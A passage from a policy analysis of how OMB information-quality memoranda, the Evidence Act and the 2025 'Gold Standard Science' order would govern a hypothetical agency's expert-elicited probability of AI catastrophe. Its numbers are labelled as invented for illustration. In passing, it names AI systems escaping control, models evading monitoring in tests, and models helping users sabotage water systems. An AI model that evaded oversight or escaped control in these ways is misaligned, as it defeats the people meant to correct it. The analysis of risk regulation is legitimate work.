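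The withdrawal did not change the "adopt or adapt" instruction, which remains in the 2002 guidelines. The Office of Management and Budget still listed M-07-24 among its government-wide information quality documents in an index it updated in or after December 2023. The hypothetical agency would therefore have to follow its own version of the five items and take account of the 2007 principles, as well as the separate rules on uncertainty that followed the 2025 executive order. It could ignore the nine standards, though they remain a useful list of questions OIRA might ask.

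### Which objections apply to a single estimate of AI catastrophe

Some of the Council's objections matter little here. The agency knows from the start that its report will support a rule, so it does not have to guess whether the report will be influential. Death is also clearly an adverse effect. The concern about vulnerable people largely disappears if the catastrophe kills everyone, but it still applies to smaller disasters. An attack on power grids, for example, would be most dangerous for people who depend on medical equipment.

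The objection to averaging applies fully to estimates of AI catastrophe. The National Research Council quoted its own 1994 warning against averaging "fundamentally different predictions" without considering the decision that each would lead to. Suppose five experts put the probability of catastrophe at 0.1 percent and five others put it at 50 percent. The median and the mean are both about 25 percent, which none of the ten believes. The first five might see no need for new regulation, while the others might want to stop companies from building more capable models. A testing rule justified by the 25 percent figure could strike the first group as wasteful and the second as far too weak.

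The agency can reasonably reply that it must choose a policy before anyone knows which group is right, and that decision theory, as the Council's 1994 report acknowledged, recommends weighing each possibility by its probability. The objection is therefore strong against publishing only the average, but much weaker against calculating one. The agency could answer most of the objection by showing both groups of answers and what each implies for the rule.

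A similar problem arises with a less extreme panel, whose answers range from 0.1 to 50 percent and are heavily skewed. The committee warned that a central estimate may not reasonably represent a skewed distribution. It also said that treating "central" and "expected" as synonyms is misleading, and this panel's expected value, or mean, is about three times its median. Under the drinking-water law, an agency is to report the expected risk or a central estimate, so it could satisfy the wording with either figure, but it should at least say which one it chose.

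The committee was more favorable to expert judgment itself. It sorted methods for handling uncertainty into those that scientists accept as standard, those they use without agreeing on a standard, and those still in research. It put expert judgment in the second group, and noted that nuclear regulators had combined experts' answers both with equal weights and with weights based on performance. It concluded that OMB should not require any particular method until practice had settled. An agency could still use expert judgment, but it could not claim that its way of combining ten answers was the accepted one.

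An estimate that experts build from separate steps can also be wrong because the steps are related. The committee criticized OMB for not addressing dependence between uncertain quantities in the bulletin. Suppose an expert puts the chance that a company builds a dangerous system at 50 percent, the chance that such a system escapes control at 20 percent, and the chance that people would fail to stop a typical dangerous system at 20 percent. Multiplying the three gives 2 percent. But a system able to escape is probably more capable than a typical one, and so harder to stop. If the chance of failing to stop an escaped system is 80 percent, the result is 8 percent. Even before averaging anything, an agency that asked for the three probabilities separately, without telling experts to assume that the earlier steps had happened, could be wrong by a factor of four.

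The committee also worried that OMB's request for a probability distribution "where feasible" would be enforced selectively, with "feasible" read more strictly for studies with unwelcome results. The same could happen with AI. Officials who opposed the testing rule could insist on a full distribution that no panel could credibly provide, while officials who supported it could accept 3.5 percent with a short caveat.

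Comparisons with familiar risks would probably do more harm than good. The committee used lightning, which kills roughly one American in a million each year, to show how easily such comparisons mislead. If the 3.5 percent referred only to extinction and the risk were constant from 2026 to 2100, each person's risk would be about 1 in 2,100 a year, nearly 500 times the risk from lightning. But lightning kills people one at a time and leaves everyone else alive, and readers may care about that difference more than the ratio.

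Nuclear power offers the closest precedent for a disputed number of this kind, and the committee recounted its history. In 1957 a government study of reactor accidents said that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact probability of a major release. The 1975 Reactor Safety Study tried to estimate it by breaking accidents into chains of smaller failures. Outside reviewers criticized the work severely, and in 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission said it did not consider the study's estimate of overall risk reliable. The Commission still credited the study with mapping many accident sequences and showing how to estimate those for which data existed. After the accident at Three Mile Island, two influential inquiries recommended that regulators use such methods more.

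The hypothetical agency could similarly put most of its effort into the steps that people can measure. Following the perchlorate example, it could lead with how often current models evade monitoring in tests, a measurable precursor of losing control, rather than with the probability of catastrophe. It would have to show that this precursor leads toward catastrophe, which scientists could do for iodide and the thyroid but nobody has yet done for AI.

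## Documenting data, models and code under the 2019 memorandum and the Evidence Act

Outsiders can check the hypothetical agency's risk estimate only if they can get the data, models and code behind it. OMB's 2002 guidelines call for transparency about data and methods but give little detail on what to release. OMB added detail in its 2019 memorandum, M-19-15, whose third part contains five numbered updates on influential information. A separate statute, the Evidence Act, governs how agencies store, list and share all kinds of data.

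### Assumptions and scenarios

In update 3.1, the Office of Management and Budget borrowed a passage from a 2010 White House memorandum on scientific integrity. According to the passage, agencies should explain their assumptions, put uncertainties in context, and describe the probabilities of optimistic and pessimistic projections, including the best and worst cases.

This is awkward when the estimate is itself a probability, but the agency could ask each expert to break her answer into scenarios. Suppose the expert who said 5 percent sees a 40 percent chance that companies will build systems more capable than people by 2040. She puts the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 11 percent if they do and 1 percent if they don't:

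(0.4 × 11) + (0.6 × 1) = 4.4 + 0.6 = 5 percent

A reader who shares her view of the danger but thinks such systems are 80 percent likely can recalculate the total as 9 percent, which would be impossible with only the 5 percent figure.

The agency should publish each expert's scenario answers, because the medians of separate categories may not add up to 100 percent. Suppose three experts divide 100 percent among no catastrophe, a catastrophe short of extinction, and extinction. The first answers 90, 9 and 1, the second 90, 1 and 9, and the third 98, 1 and 1. The medians are 90, 1 and 1, which total 92 percent.

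In its 2023 answers to agencies, the Office of Management and Budget wrote that scenario probabilities may not always be feasible, or useful to readers. It also admitted that it had accidentally omitted the words "where appropriate" when copying the 2010 passage, and told agencies that the omission did not change policy. Agencies may rely on professional judgment about such tools, provided the public can tell whether the information suits both the public's use and the agency's. An agency could therefore describe its worst case in words if its experts refused to put a number on it. The hypothetical agency would find that hard to justify, because it argues for the rule on the assumption that the experts can put a number on catastrophe.

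### Code, purchased models and machine learning

Under update 3.2, an agency that uses specialized computer code in an analysis should publish the code if law and policy allow. Specialized code would include a program that weights experts by their past accuracy or simulates the rule's benefits. A spreadsheet formula for a median would hardly qualify, but the agency might as well publish that too.

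Critics of M-19-15 thought OMB had ignored the burden of disclosure. Andrew Rosenberg of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, told E&E News that OMB had given no indication of how agencies would do the work. This objection is serious for a study with thousands of medical records, but weak for an estimate of AI catastrophe based on ten answers and a short program.

When results come from statistical models or machine learning, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) requires the agency, at a minimum, to be transparent about the specific methods, design parameters, equations or algorithms, parameters and assumptions. In a footnote, OMB added that the 2002 guidelines apply to any current or future form of AI that an agency uses to create information it disseminates.

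Suppose the agency uses a commercial language model to sort the experts' written reasons by theme, and reports that seven of the ten worry mainly about losing control of AI systems. The agency can publish the model's name and version, the settings and instructions it used, and every output. It can't publish the model's numerical weights if the developer keeps them secret, and OMB doesn't say whether "parameters" includes weights.

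Under Update 3.3, an agency that creates influential information from non-government sources should publish enough about the data and analysis for the public to reproduce its conclusions. A strict reading would exclude many commercial models. But OMB also accepts limits on disclosing proprietary material, and in 2023 it repeated its 2002 position that especially rigorous robustness checks can be an alternative. For example, the agency could have two employees sort the reasons independently, run a second model, and publish how often both employees and both models agreed. With only ten short explanations, it would be easier for the employees to sort them without the models.

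A purchased probability of catastrophe would be much harder to defend. If the seller kept its model secret, the agency's employees could not repeat the work by hand. The Office of Management and Budget wrote in 2023 that an agency without access to the data behind a published analysis is still responsible for assessing whether those data are fit for its purpose. The agency would struggle to make that assessment if nobody there had seen the forecast's inputs.

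### Open data under the Evidence Act

The Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018, usually called the Evidence Act, includes a title on open data. OMB took six years to explain how agencies should comply with it, in *Phase 2 Implementation of the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018* (M-25-05, 2025). The title's duties apply whether or not the data are influential, and some apply even if the agency never publishes the data.

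These duties cover each *data asset*, which the Act defines as a collection of data elements or datasets that may be grouped together. OMB adds that the data must have some structure and a logical connection. A spreadsheet of ten experts' answers qualifies, but ten interview transcripts in ordinary prose probably do not. Agencies have reasonable discretion in deciding what qualifies. A database an agency buys under contract can be a data asset even if a private party owns the contents, so hiring a research firm to question the experts would not necessarily avoid these duties.

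For its spreadsheet, the hypothetical agency would have to:

- list it in a public inventory within 90 days of creating it, with the name and definition of every variable;
- keep a copy in an open format, such as a plain-text CSV table, even if staff work in Excel;
- decide whether to release the data through the federal catalog at Data.gov.

The inventory could reveal the project before the report is ready, because a variable called "probability of human extinction from AI by 2100" would attract attention. The agency may redact details it would withhold under the Freedom of Information Act, but must cite the exemption.

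An agency deciding whether to release data first checks whether the law permits it, since the Evidence Act creates no new authority to disclose protected data. The agency then weighs the public interest against risks to national security, privacy, intellectual property and contracts. OMB wrote that "in case of doubt, openness should prevail." It suggested several criteria for choosing which data to review first, including whether the data support influential information under M-19-15, help to test an AI system, or would make research findings easier to reproduce. The experts' answers meet at least the first and last of these.

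Data.gov links to data but does not store it. In the Congressional Research Service's *OMB Releases OPEN Government Data Act Guidance* (2025), Meghan Stuessy asked whether data could disappear from view as agency websites change between administrations. The risk is real for a disputed estimate supporting a disputed rule, so the agency should also put its files in the rulemaking docket.

### Protecting the experts' answers

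Under update 3.4 of M-19-15, agencies should prioritize opening up the data and models behind influential information, within the limits of privacy, confidentiality and proprietary rights. Update 3.5 encourages *tiered access*, in which an agency keeps several versions of a dataset and gives more detail to users who accept more controls. The hypothetical agency could publish the numerical answers, let researchers read the written reasons under a confidentiality agreement, and withhold the list matching names to answers.

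Anonymity is difficult with only ten experts. OMB warns of the *mosaic effect*, in which a dataset that seems harmless identifies someone when a reader combines it with other information. If the AI report named its experts and labeled their answers only by letter, as EPA did, but also listed the expert's field beside each answer, readers could identify the answer of a panel's only economist. Removing the field might not help if an expert had already said "20 percent" in a public interview and only one row contained that number. Before interviewing the experts, the agency should explain this risk and ask whether they would accept having their names attached to their answers.

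Randomly altering the numbers would be worse. If the agency moved each answer by up to one percentage point, the median of 3.5 percent could become anything from 2.5 to 4.5 percent, and the lowest answer, 0.1 percent, could become negative. OMB allows agencies to alter data for privacy, but they must explain how the change limits use of the data, how to replicate the technique, and how uncertain each altered value is. They must also explain how users can access the originals and state that they altered the data only to protect privacy and confidentiality. Meeting all these conditions would take a lot of work for ten numbers, and the altered estimate would be less useful than the original.

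Confidential data do not automatically disqualify a study. When M-19-15 came out, Marlo Lewis of the Competitive Enterprise Institute told E&E News that the memorandum did not make reproducibility "a litmus test." The Office of Management and Budget later confirmed that an agency may use published, peer-reviewed research even if it cannot release the underlying data. It encouraged agencies to offer limited access where they can, for example by redacting variables.

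### Whether the memoranda are still in force

Both memoranda appear to be in force as of October 2026. The Biden administration issued M-25-05 in its last days, and two weeks into Trump's second term the Congressional Research Service wrote that it "remains in effect." In August 2025 the Federal Housing Finance Agency issued its *Open Data Plan* (2025) to meet the memorandum's requirements. In May 2026, *Implementing OMB M-25-05 in Wildland Fire Data Management* (Hannemann 2026) still presented a plan for carrying it out. Most of M-25-05's main deadlines, including those for complete inventories and open formats, fell on September 30, 2026.

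Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) reports that in January OMB rescinded two other Biden-era memoranda, both on software security. M-25-05 cites them in a footnote on purchasing, but its data requirements do not depend on them.

OMB does not appear to have replaced M-19-15, which dates from Trump's first term, though there is less recent evidence about it. OMB relied on it in M-25-05, and GovCDOIQ's *OMB M-19-15 Improving Implementation of the Information Quality Act*, a reference page for federal data officials, still presents it as current guidance.

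### Files for the hypothetical report

The agency has to write some of the documentation before the first interview. The Paperwork Reduction Act generally requires OMB's approval before an agency asks ten or more people outside the federal government the same questions, and the panel is just large enough to need approval. Under M-19-15, the agency should use its request for approval to describe later uses of the data, including the testing rule.

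OMB does not prescribe a list of files, but the following set would cover both memoranda:

| File | Contents |
|---|---|
| Question wording | Every question as the experts saw it, the definition of catastrophe, and any briefing material |
| Recruitment | Selection criteria, sources of nominations, dates and payments |
| Response rate | How many people the agency invited, how many declined or dropped out, and which questions the rest skipped |
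| Anonymized answers | A CSV table with one row per expert, labeled by letter, with ranges and both original and revised answers |
| Data dictionary | The definition and unit of each column |
| Scenarios | Each expert's probability for each scenario, and for catastrophe within it |
| Aggregation code | The program that calculates the median, the mean, the geometric mean of odds and the rule's benefits, with the software version |
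| Assumptions | The $100 trillion loss, the 75-year period and the share of risk that testing removes, with a reason for each |
| Access instructions | What the agency has withheld, why, and how researchers can apply to see it |

The response rate may be the most revealing entry. Suppose the agency invited 40 experts and 30 declined. If all 30 thought the risk was below 1 percent, the median for the full group would also be below 1 percent, rather than 3.5 percent. The agency cannot know what they thought, but it can report their fields and employers in aggregate, along with any reasons they gave for declining. Readers could then judge whether the experts who took part were unusually worried.

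Before publication, someone who did not work on the report should download the files, run the code and check whether it reproduces the 3.5 percent figure. This would catch a missing file or an undocumented correction before an AI company's consultants found it.

### The Information Quality Assurance Act

A bill in Congress, H.R. 6329, would put some of these disclosure duties into statute. Its sponsor, Representative Lisa McClain, a Michigan Republican, said that officials should not "gamble with American jobs and family budgets using bad data," according to the House Oversight Committee's *House Passes Oversight Committee Legislation to Improve Information Access* (2026). The House passed the bill by 362 votes to 1 in February 2026, and as of June it was still before the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. If the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends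 in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it, as they did with a version from the previous Congress, which the U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 118-284* covers.

The bill before the U.S. Congress keeps OMB's "clear and substantial impact" test for influential information but broadens it to cover information of any kind, not only scientific, financial or statistical information. The impact can come from an agency's reliance on the information as well as from its dissemination, and it can be on public actions and statements as well as policies. However, the new duties would apply only to information that agencies use for rules and guidance or to explain them. The bill would therefore change little if the hypothetical agency published its estimate without proposing a rule or guidance.

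The docket requirements apply whether or not the information is influential. For any rule, the agency would have to place in the public docket the "critical factual material" it relied on and cite its other sources. If it asked for comments on the rule, it would have to invite comments on that material too. The bill does not define "critical factual material," but an estimate that accounts for most of a rule's benefits would surely qualify, as would the ten answers it is based on. The agency would have to post them in the open, machine-readable form that M-25-05 describes, so a scanned table would not be enough.

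Agencies would have to withhold anything a statute prohibits them from disclosing, and could take costs into account. They would have to explain in the docket why any material was missing and describe any steps to widen access. If a company owned the material, the agency could cite or describe it, name the owner, and tell readers how to request a full copy. Congress would authorize no extra money for this work.

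The bill also covers changes made after the comment period. If the expert who said 5 percent then lowered her answer to 1 percent, the panel's median would fall from 3.5 to 1.5 percent. The agency would have to add the revised answers to the docket in a timely manner, but it would not have to reopen the comment period.

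## Disclosing uncertainty under the 2025 executive order on science

Published data and code let outsiders recalculate the hypothetical agency's figure, but most readers will see only the report, so the agency has to explain there how uncertain the figure is. Executive Order 14303, which President Trump signed on May 23, 2025, sets rules for that explanation (Federal Register, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, 2025). The order binds every agency employee who generates, uses, interprets or communicates scientific information, and agencies must hold contractors to it as far as is practicable and lawful.

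Unlike the IQA, the order covers what an agency uses internally as well as what it publishes. It uses OMB's phrase "representation of knowledge such as facts or data" but omits OMB's exclusion for opinions. An agency that published ten experts' probabilities as the experts' own opinions could stay outside the IQA, but it would probably have to follow the order once it used those probabilities in a decision.

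### The nine criteria

The order defines "Gold Standard Science" by nine criteria and left the White House science office to explain them, which OSTP (2025) did in guidance issued on June 23. For the hypothetical report, they could mean the following:

| Criterion | Possible meaning for the ten-expert report |
|---|---|
| Reproducible | Other researchers, using other methods, reach similar figures |
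| Transparent | The agency publishes the questions, answers, code and funding sources |
| Communicative of error and uncertainty | The report gives ranges and explains what the figure does not establish |
| Collaborative and interdisciplinary | The panel includes people who study disasters as well as people who build AI |
| Skeptical of findings and assumptions | The agency has a critic of the estimate help design the study |
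| Structured for falsifiability | Experts also make predictions that events could soon contradict |
| Subject to unbiased peer review | Independent reviewers with differing views examine the draft |
| Accepting of negative results | The agency reports tests in which AI models behaved safely |
| Without conflicts of interest | Experts and reviewers disclose their ties to AI companies |

The first criterion, reproducibility, reopens the argument about whether a second panel has to agree with the first. OSTP defines reproducibility as the ability of independent researchers to test a hypothesis through several methods and consistently get results that confirm or refute it. It calls repeating a study under the same conditions replicability. OMB's 2002 definition of reproducibility covers only reanalysis of the same data, so an AI company could cite OSTP's definition to argue that a second panel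 must confirm the first panel's results, which OMB declined to require.

The agency could answer that OSTP was setting aims for research, while OMB's definition still governs what agencies publish. But under the order, employees must base their evaluations of scientific information on OSTP's guidance unless the law requires otherwise, so the company would have a real argument. A second panel would be the safest response. If Congress passed the pending information quality bill, OMB could reconcile the two definitions when it updated its guidelines, and agencies would then have another year to revise their own.

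### Publishing data and models

An agency must publish the data, analyses and conclusions behind influential scientific information that it produces or uses. It must also publish the models it used to generate that information, including source code. These duties apply only to material the agency has, and only as far as is practicable and consistent with law, national security, privacy and business confidentiality.

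Much of this repeats OMB's 2019 memorandum, but the order adds a restriction on secrecy. Exemption 5 of the Freedom of Information Act protects internal agency deliberations. Employees can no longer use it to withhold these models unless the agency head authorizes this in writing after notifying OSTP's director. Suppose the agency's staff calculated the testing rule's benefits with the mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds, but published only the mean-based result. They could not withhold the program behind that result as an internal working paper. Whether they could withhold the other two versions is less clear, because the agency did not use them to generate the published figure.

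The order exempts risk models that guide enforcement. The agency could keep secret a program that selects which AI developers to inspect.

### Carrying uncertainty through a calculation

When employees use scientific information in a decision, they must document the uncertainties, including how uncertainty "propagates throughout any models used in the analysis." The agency multiplies the probability of catastrophe by other uncertain numbers, so a range for that probability alone would not be enough.

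The earlier calculation, which assumed a $100 trillion loss and testing that removes one-hundredth of the risk, put the benefits at about $470 million a year, against costs of $600 million. Suppose the agency sees a 90 percent chance that a much larger and better informed panel would give a figure within a factor of ten of 3.5 percent. Suppose it is equally unsure about the share of the risk that testing removes. If both numbers were too low by a factor of ten, the benefits would be too low by a factor of 100. But independent errors often partly cancel. If both follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the combined error is

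√(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41 powers of ten, or a factor of about 26

The 90 percent range for the benefits is therefore about $18 million to $12 billion a year. Based on the single figure of $470 million, the rule seemed to cost more than it was worth, but the range is too wide to tell whether it would. The agency would also have to state that it assumed the errors in its estimates were independent. If AI systems that are hard to control are also hard to test, a high probability of catastrophe would tend to go with less effective testing, which would narrow the range.

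The order applies to public statements too. Employees must communicate the degree of uncertainty and refer to any material assumptions behind a model's output. An official who announced only "a 3.5 percent chance of catastrophe" would not comply.

### Weighing the evidence

Employees must also apply a "weight of scientific evidence" approach, which means considering each relevant piece of information according to its quality and relevance, then combining the pieces openly before reaching a judgment. They should consider at least study design, fitness for purpose, replicability, peer review, and the transparency and reliability of the data.

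The order doesn't assign weights to these factors, and they conflict for AI catastrophe. A laboratory test of whether a model evades monitoring is easy to repeat, but it reveals little about the chance that millions of people will die by 2100. An expert can estimate that chance directly, but nobody can replicate her reasoning. The agency would have to explain how it weighed relevance against reproducibility.

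An opinion article in Undark (2026) warned that the order's name could distort choices of method. The order does not mandate any single method, but the label "gold standard science" implies that some kinds of science are better than others regardless of the question. An official could use the label to dismiss expert elicitation in favor of experiments, even though no experiment could supply the probability the agency needs.

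### Enforcement inside the agency

Each agency head designates a senior appointee to run the process for evaluating alleged violations. This person must be a presidential appointee, someone performing such an appointee's duties, or a non-career member of the Senior Executive Service, the government's corps of top managers. The process must allow for correcting scientific information, consistent with the IQA's procedures. The senior appointee may refer employees for discipline if they broke agency policy.

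The appointee may consult officials with scientific expertise when setting up the process, but the order does not require the appointee to consult them on individual cases. Unless a law provides otherwise, this process is the only way to handle alleged violations. The order also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. An AI company that considered the 3.5 percent figure too high could try to persuade the appointee or file an ordinary request for correction under the IQA.

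OMB's director may waive any of the order's requirements for good cause at an agency head's request. For foreign affairs, military, national security and homeland security functions, the order applies only as far as the agency head decides. If the Department of Homeland Security published the estimate as part of such a function, its secretary could decide not to apply the order, but the IQA would still apply.

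### What agencies have done since

Agencies had to publish implementation plans by August 22, 2025, and then report every year by September 1, starting in 2026. *‘Gold Standard Science’ Plans Emphasize Existing Agency Efforts* (Daniel, 2025) found that the first plans mostly continued or expanded existing policies, despite the order's language of reform. For example, the Department of Energy's *Gold Standard Science* states that much of the department's culture and management already reflects the nine criteria.

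The Department of Commerce (2025) described OSTP's guidance as applying to "generating science," meaning the creation of new knowledge through inquiry, experiment and observation. Questioning ten experts probably counts because it produces new data, but averaging already published estimates might not. The order's own rules on uncertainty and unlikely scenarios would apply in either case, because they cover the use of science in decisions.

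Agencies made some substantive changes in 2026. HHS (2026), the federal health department, reported that it had revised its scientific integrity policy to support publishing raw data and code and registering study plans in advance. In July, OSTP released a report, *Science: A New Golden Age*, with a joint OSTP and OMB memorandum on research priorities for fiscal year 2028. The memorandum directs agencies to carry out the report's recommendations. These are mainly about how the government funds and organizes research, so the memorandum matters less to the hypothetical agency than one the Environmental Protection Agency issued in April on cautious assumptions in risk assessment.

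### Highly unlikely and overly precautionary scenarios

Two of the order's examples of misleading science are worst cases. According to the order, the National Marine Fisheries Service relied on a projection of the North Atlantic right whale population that it believed was "very likely" wrong, and a federal appeals court overturned the agency's resulting opinion. The order also criticizes agencies for using RCP 8.5, a climate scenario with very high emissions. It calls the scenario's assumptions highly unlikely, including coal use that exceeds estimates of recoverable reserves.

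The order's remedy is section 4(e), which says employees "shall be transparent" about how likely their assumptions and scenarios are. They should rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary assumptions and scenarios" in decisions only where "required by law or otherwise pertinent to the agency's action."

The wording gives the hypothetical agency a lot of discretion. Transparency is mandatory ("shall"), but the limit on reliance is only a "should." Because the limit applies to decisions, a report that supported no decision would not violate it. The phrase "highly unlikely *and* overly precautionary" suggests that a scenario has to be both, although an official could read it as covering scenarios that are only one or the other.

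The order doesn't define "highly unlikely." For comparison, nuclear regulators have studied ground shaking expected less than once in 10,000 years, which has at most a 0.75 percent chance of occurring in 75 years. By that standard, a 3.5 percent probability is large enough to plan for, but it is less clear whether one expert's estimate of 0.1 percent is.

The exceptions are broad and could cover AI catastrophe even if it is highly unlikely. The 2022 law behind Homeland Security's assessment of global catastrophic risks specifically covers human extinction, so an agency carrying out that law could hardly leave out unlikely catastrophes. The second exception, for scenarios "otherwise pertinent" to the action, would cover almost any rule meant to prevent a catastrophe. Section 4(d) could be stricter, because it requires the science to fit the legal standard for the decision. If the statute behind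 the testing rule let the agency address only reasonably foreseeable harm, the agency would have to show that the catastrophe was reasonably foreseeable.

#### Assuming a catastrophe and assigning it a probability

The agency's best defense is that it never assumes a catastrophe will happen. If it treated catastrophe as certain, removing one-hundredth of the risk would be worth $1 trillion, or about $13 billion a year, which is 22 times the cost of testing. With a probability of 3.5 percent, the annual benefit falls to $470 million, which is less than the cost. The first calculation treats an unlikely scenario as a fact, while the second weights the scenario by its probability and states that probability, as section 4(e) requires.

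A stated probability can still hide overly precautionary assumptions. *Future Development and Use of Risk Assessments*, the April memorandum from EPA's deputy administrator (Fotouhi 2026), describes how this happens with chemicals. If analysts choose a cautious value at every step, the "safe" exposure they calculate can be far below levels that occur naturally. Critics said EPA's toxicity value for ethylene oxide, a gas used to sterilize medical equipment, was at least 10,000 times lower than levels naturally present in the human body. Fotouhi told EPA's regulatory offices to review past actions that used values from the program that produced that one. He did not cite section 4(e), but his concern is the same.

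Suppose an expert's best estimates are a 50 percent chance that companies build a dangerous system, a 20 percent chance that such a system escapes control, and a 35 percent chance that people fail to stop one that has escaped:

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.35 = 3.5 percent

If the agency replaced each number with the highest value she considered plausible, the result could be much higher:

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 28 percent

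No single number rose by more than a factor of 2.5, but their product is eight times as high. The agency should therefore ask for best estimates at every step and show the cautious values separately.

Section 4(e) has no matching limit on overly optimistic assumptions. An official who assumed that AI companies would fix every dangerous fault before release would have to disclose how likely that was, but the order doesn't discourage relying on the assumption. This difference in treatment could bias decisions against regulation.

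### Falsifiability and a forecast about 2100

OSTP's guidance calls for precise hypotheses, measurable criteria for rejecting them, and study plans registered in advance. A probability of catastrophe by 2100 meets all of these standards poorly, partly because testing it takes three-quarters of a century and partly because the result may be weak evidence. If 2100 passes without a catastrophe, the expert who said 0.1 percent will have assigned that outcome 99.9 percent, and the expert who said 50 percent will have assigned it 50 percent. The evidence would favor the first expert by only 2 to 1. It would barely distinguish her answer from the panel's median of 3.5 percent, which implies a 96.5 percent chance of no catastrophe.

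Neither the order nor the guidance prohibits an agency from using information that fails one of the nine criteria. In *White House issues guidance on controversial ‘Gold Standard Science’*, STM, an association of academic publishers, also interprets the guidance as not requiring agencies to discard research that falls short.

The agency can still attach predictions that can be tested sooner. It might ask each expert how likely it is that any leading model will evade monitoring in more than a tenth of a specified set of tests by 2030. Suppose the expert who said 50 percent gives this a 90 percent chance and the expert who said 0.1 percent gives it 20 percent. The evidence would then favor the first expert by 4.5 to 1 if it happens and the second by 8 to 1 if it doesn't.

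That would test their understanding of AI systems, but not directly their views about 2100. To connect the two, the agency could ask in advance how each expert would change her estimate. If the first expert would lower her 50 percent to 30 percent when no model crossed the threshold, she should be prepared to raise it to about 52 percent when one did, because the two possibilities have to average out to her current answer:

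(0.9 × 52.2) + (0.1 × 30) ≈ 50 percent

HHS reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) routinely compares its disease forecasts with what happened and revises its models when they fail. This is a precedent for checking forecasts, though on a different subject.

The guidance's passage on extrapolation could be a greater obstacle than the falsifiability criterion. OSTP tells agencies to discourage "speculative claims or extrapolations that extend well beyond the data's scope," particularly in regulation. An agency can report that ten experts gave a median of 3.5 percent and stay within the data, but to state that the risk *is* 3.5 percent, it would need to show why these experts' judgments are a reliable guide to the risk.

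### The dispute over the order

The order's supporters point first to failed replications. According to the order, most researchers in science and engineering believe there is a reproducibility crisis, and falsified data have led to retractions of federally funded work. In CEI's *Restoring Gold Standard Science executive order directly confronts the reproducibility crisis*, Marlo Lewis called the order "a sea-change in national policy." Ian Banks of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Daniel that scientific cultures resist change and that the order is a path toward change.

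Maryam Zaringhalam of the Center for Open Science, who worked at OSTP under President Biden, replied that agencies had always been working toward these goals and had nothing to "restore." The order's claim that confidence in scientists has fallen significantly over five years is also disputed. *Executive Order ‘Restoring Gold Standard Science’* (2025), by FABBS, an association of behavioral and brain science societies, cites Pew research showing that trust was below its pre-pandemic level but had recently risen. Both replies weaken the case that agencies needed an order, but neither is an objection to the nine criteria.

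The order's complaint about climate scenarios is more relevant to AI. A worst case can mislead readers if an agency presents it as the expected outcome, and an AI report that opened with a detailed story of human extinction could do the same. But agencies have good reasons to examine worst cases, such as testing whether emergency plans would work. The complaint is much weaker when the agency states the scenario's probability alongside it.

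Critics are more worried about who applies the criteria. Jules Barbati-Dajches of the Union of Concerned Scientists told Daniel that agencies created scientific integrity policies mainly to prevent political influence, a goal that OSTP's guidance did not emphasize. The order also replaced Biden-era policies with earlier ones until agencies could write new ones. Michael Kratsios, OSTP's director, defended the use of appointees in an op-ed, arguing that people appointed to represent the public are responsible for helping to direct taxpayer-funded research. That is a good argument for letting appointees choose which research to fund, but a much weaker one for letting them decide whether a finding is correct. The order does offer some protection, since agencies' new policies should shield employees from efforts to suppress alternative scientific opinions.

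The other main charge is that officials use the "gold standard" label selectively. Daniel Jernigan, who resigned in 2025 as director of a CDC center on infectious diseases, said they apply it depending on the context and pointed to changes in the vaccine advisory committee, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration promised 'gold standard science.' Scientists say they got fool's gold* (2026). Gehrke and Pacenza (2026), in *A Year in, the Trump Administration is Exercising “Gold Standard” Suppression*, accused agencies of using the label to justify removing scientific information from public view. White House spokesman Kush Desai did not answer these specific complaints, but told the Los Angeles Times that the administration was keeping political agendas out of policymaking and that critics who had stayed silent during the pandemic were "either delusional or partisan hacks."

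Zaringhalam said that the Energy Department had not used a regular peer review process for a 2025 report that played down the effects of greenhouse gases. EPA cited that report when it proposed to rescind its finding that these gases endanger the public. Pillion (2026) reported for Inside Climate News that the final rule in February 2026 no longer cited the report and rested on EPA's reading of the Clean Air Act. Chemnick (2026), in *EPA yanks attacks on climate science from endangerment repeal*, similarly found that the agency had deleted sections disputing climate science. The episode supports the charge that officials do not hold all science to the same standard, at least at the proposal stage. It also shows that an agency can drop a disputed scientific claim if its legal argument doesn't depend on that claim.

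The order's wording would support selective use by appointees on either side of the hypothetical agency's testing rule. An opponent could call the 3.5 percent figure overly precautionary, while a supporter could call the same figure pertinent to the agency's action.

### An uncertainty statement for the hypothetical report

The agency could reduce that risk by stating the uncertainty beside the figure, where nobody could overlook it. The following draft uses the invented numbers from this and earlier sections, and sets the threshold for catastrophe at 10 million deaths:

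> The agency asked 40 experts to estimate the probability that AI will kill at least 10 million people, or cause human extinction, by 2100, and 30 declined. The other ten gave answers from 0.1 to 50 percent, with a median of 3.5 percent and a mean of about 10 percent. These figures are judgments, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check them against. The range shows how far ten people disagree and is not a confidence interval. One peer-reviewed survey of AI researchers found a median of 5 percent, and another, which asked only about extinction, found 0.5 percent. The agency multiplies an assumed loss of $100 trillion by 3.5 percent, rather than assuming that a catastrophe will happen. It estimates that testing would bring benefits of $470 million a year, at a cost of $600 million. Using the mean would raise the benefits to $1.3 billion. The 90 percent range for the benefits,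 $18 million to $12 billion, reflects uncertainty about the probability and about how much of the risk testing removes, but not about the size of the loss. The experts disagree most about whether companies will build systems they cannot control and whether people could stop one. Tests of current models provide some evidence on the first question and very little on the second. The experts also made predictions about AI systems up to 2030, and the agency will publish the results and question the experts again.

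The draft discloses that the central estimate of benefits is lower than the cost. If the agency still wanted the rule, it would have to justify using the mean or defend the rule on other evidence, such as tests in which released models helped users sabotage water systems.

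## Planning and running the peer review

The hypothetical agency must send its report and uncertainty statement to peer reviewers before publishing them. Section II of OMB's Peer Review Bulletin covers the review of all influential scientific information. Section III adds requirements for highly influential assessments, and the report would almost certainly be one because it is novel and controversial.

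### How critics changed the 2003 draft

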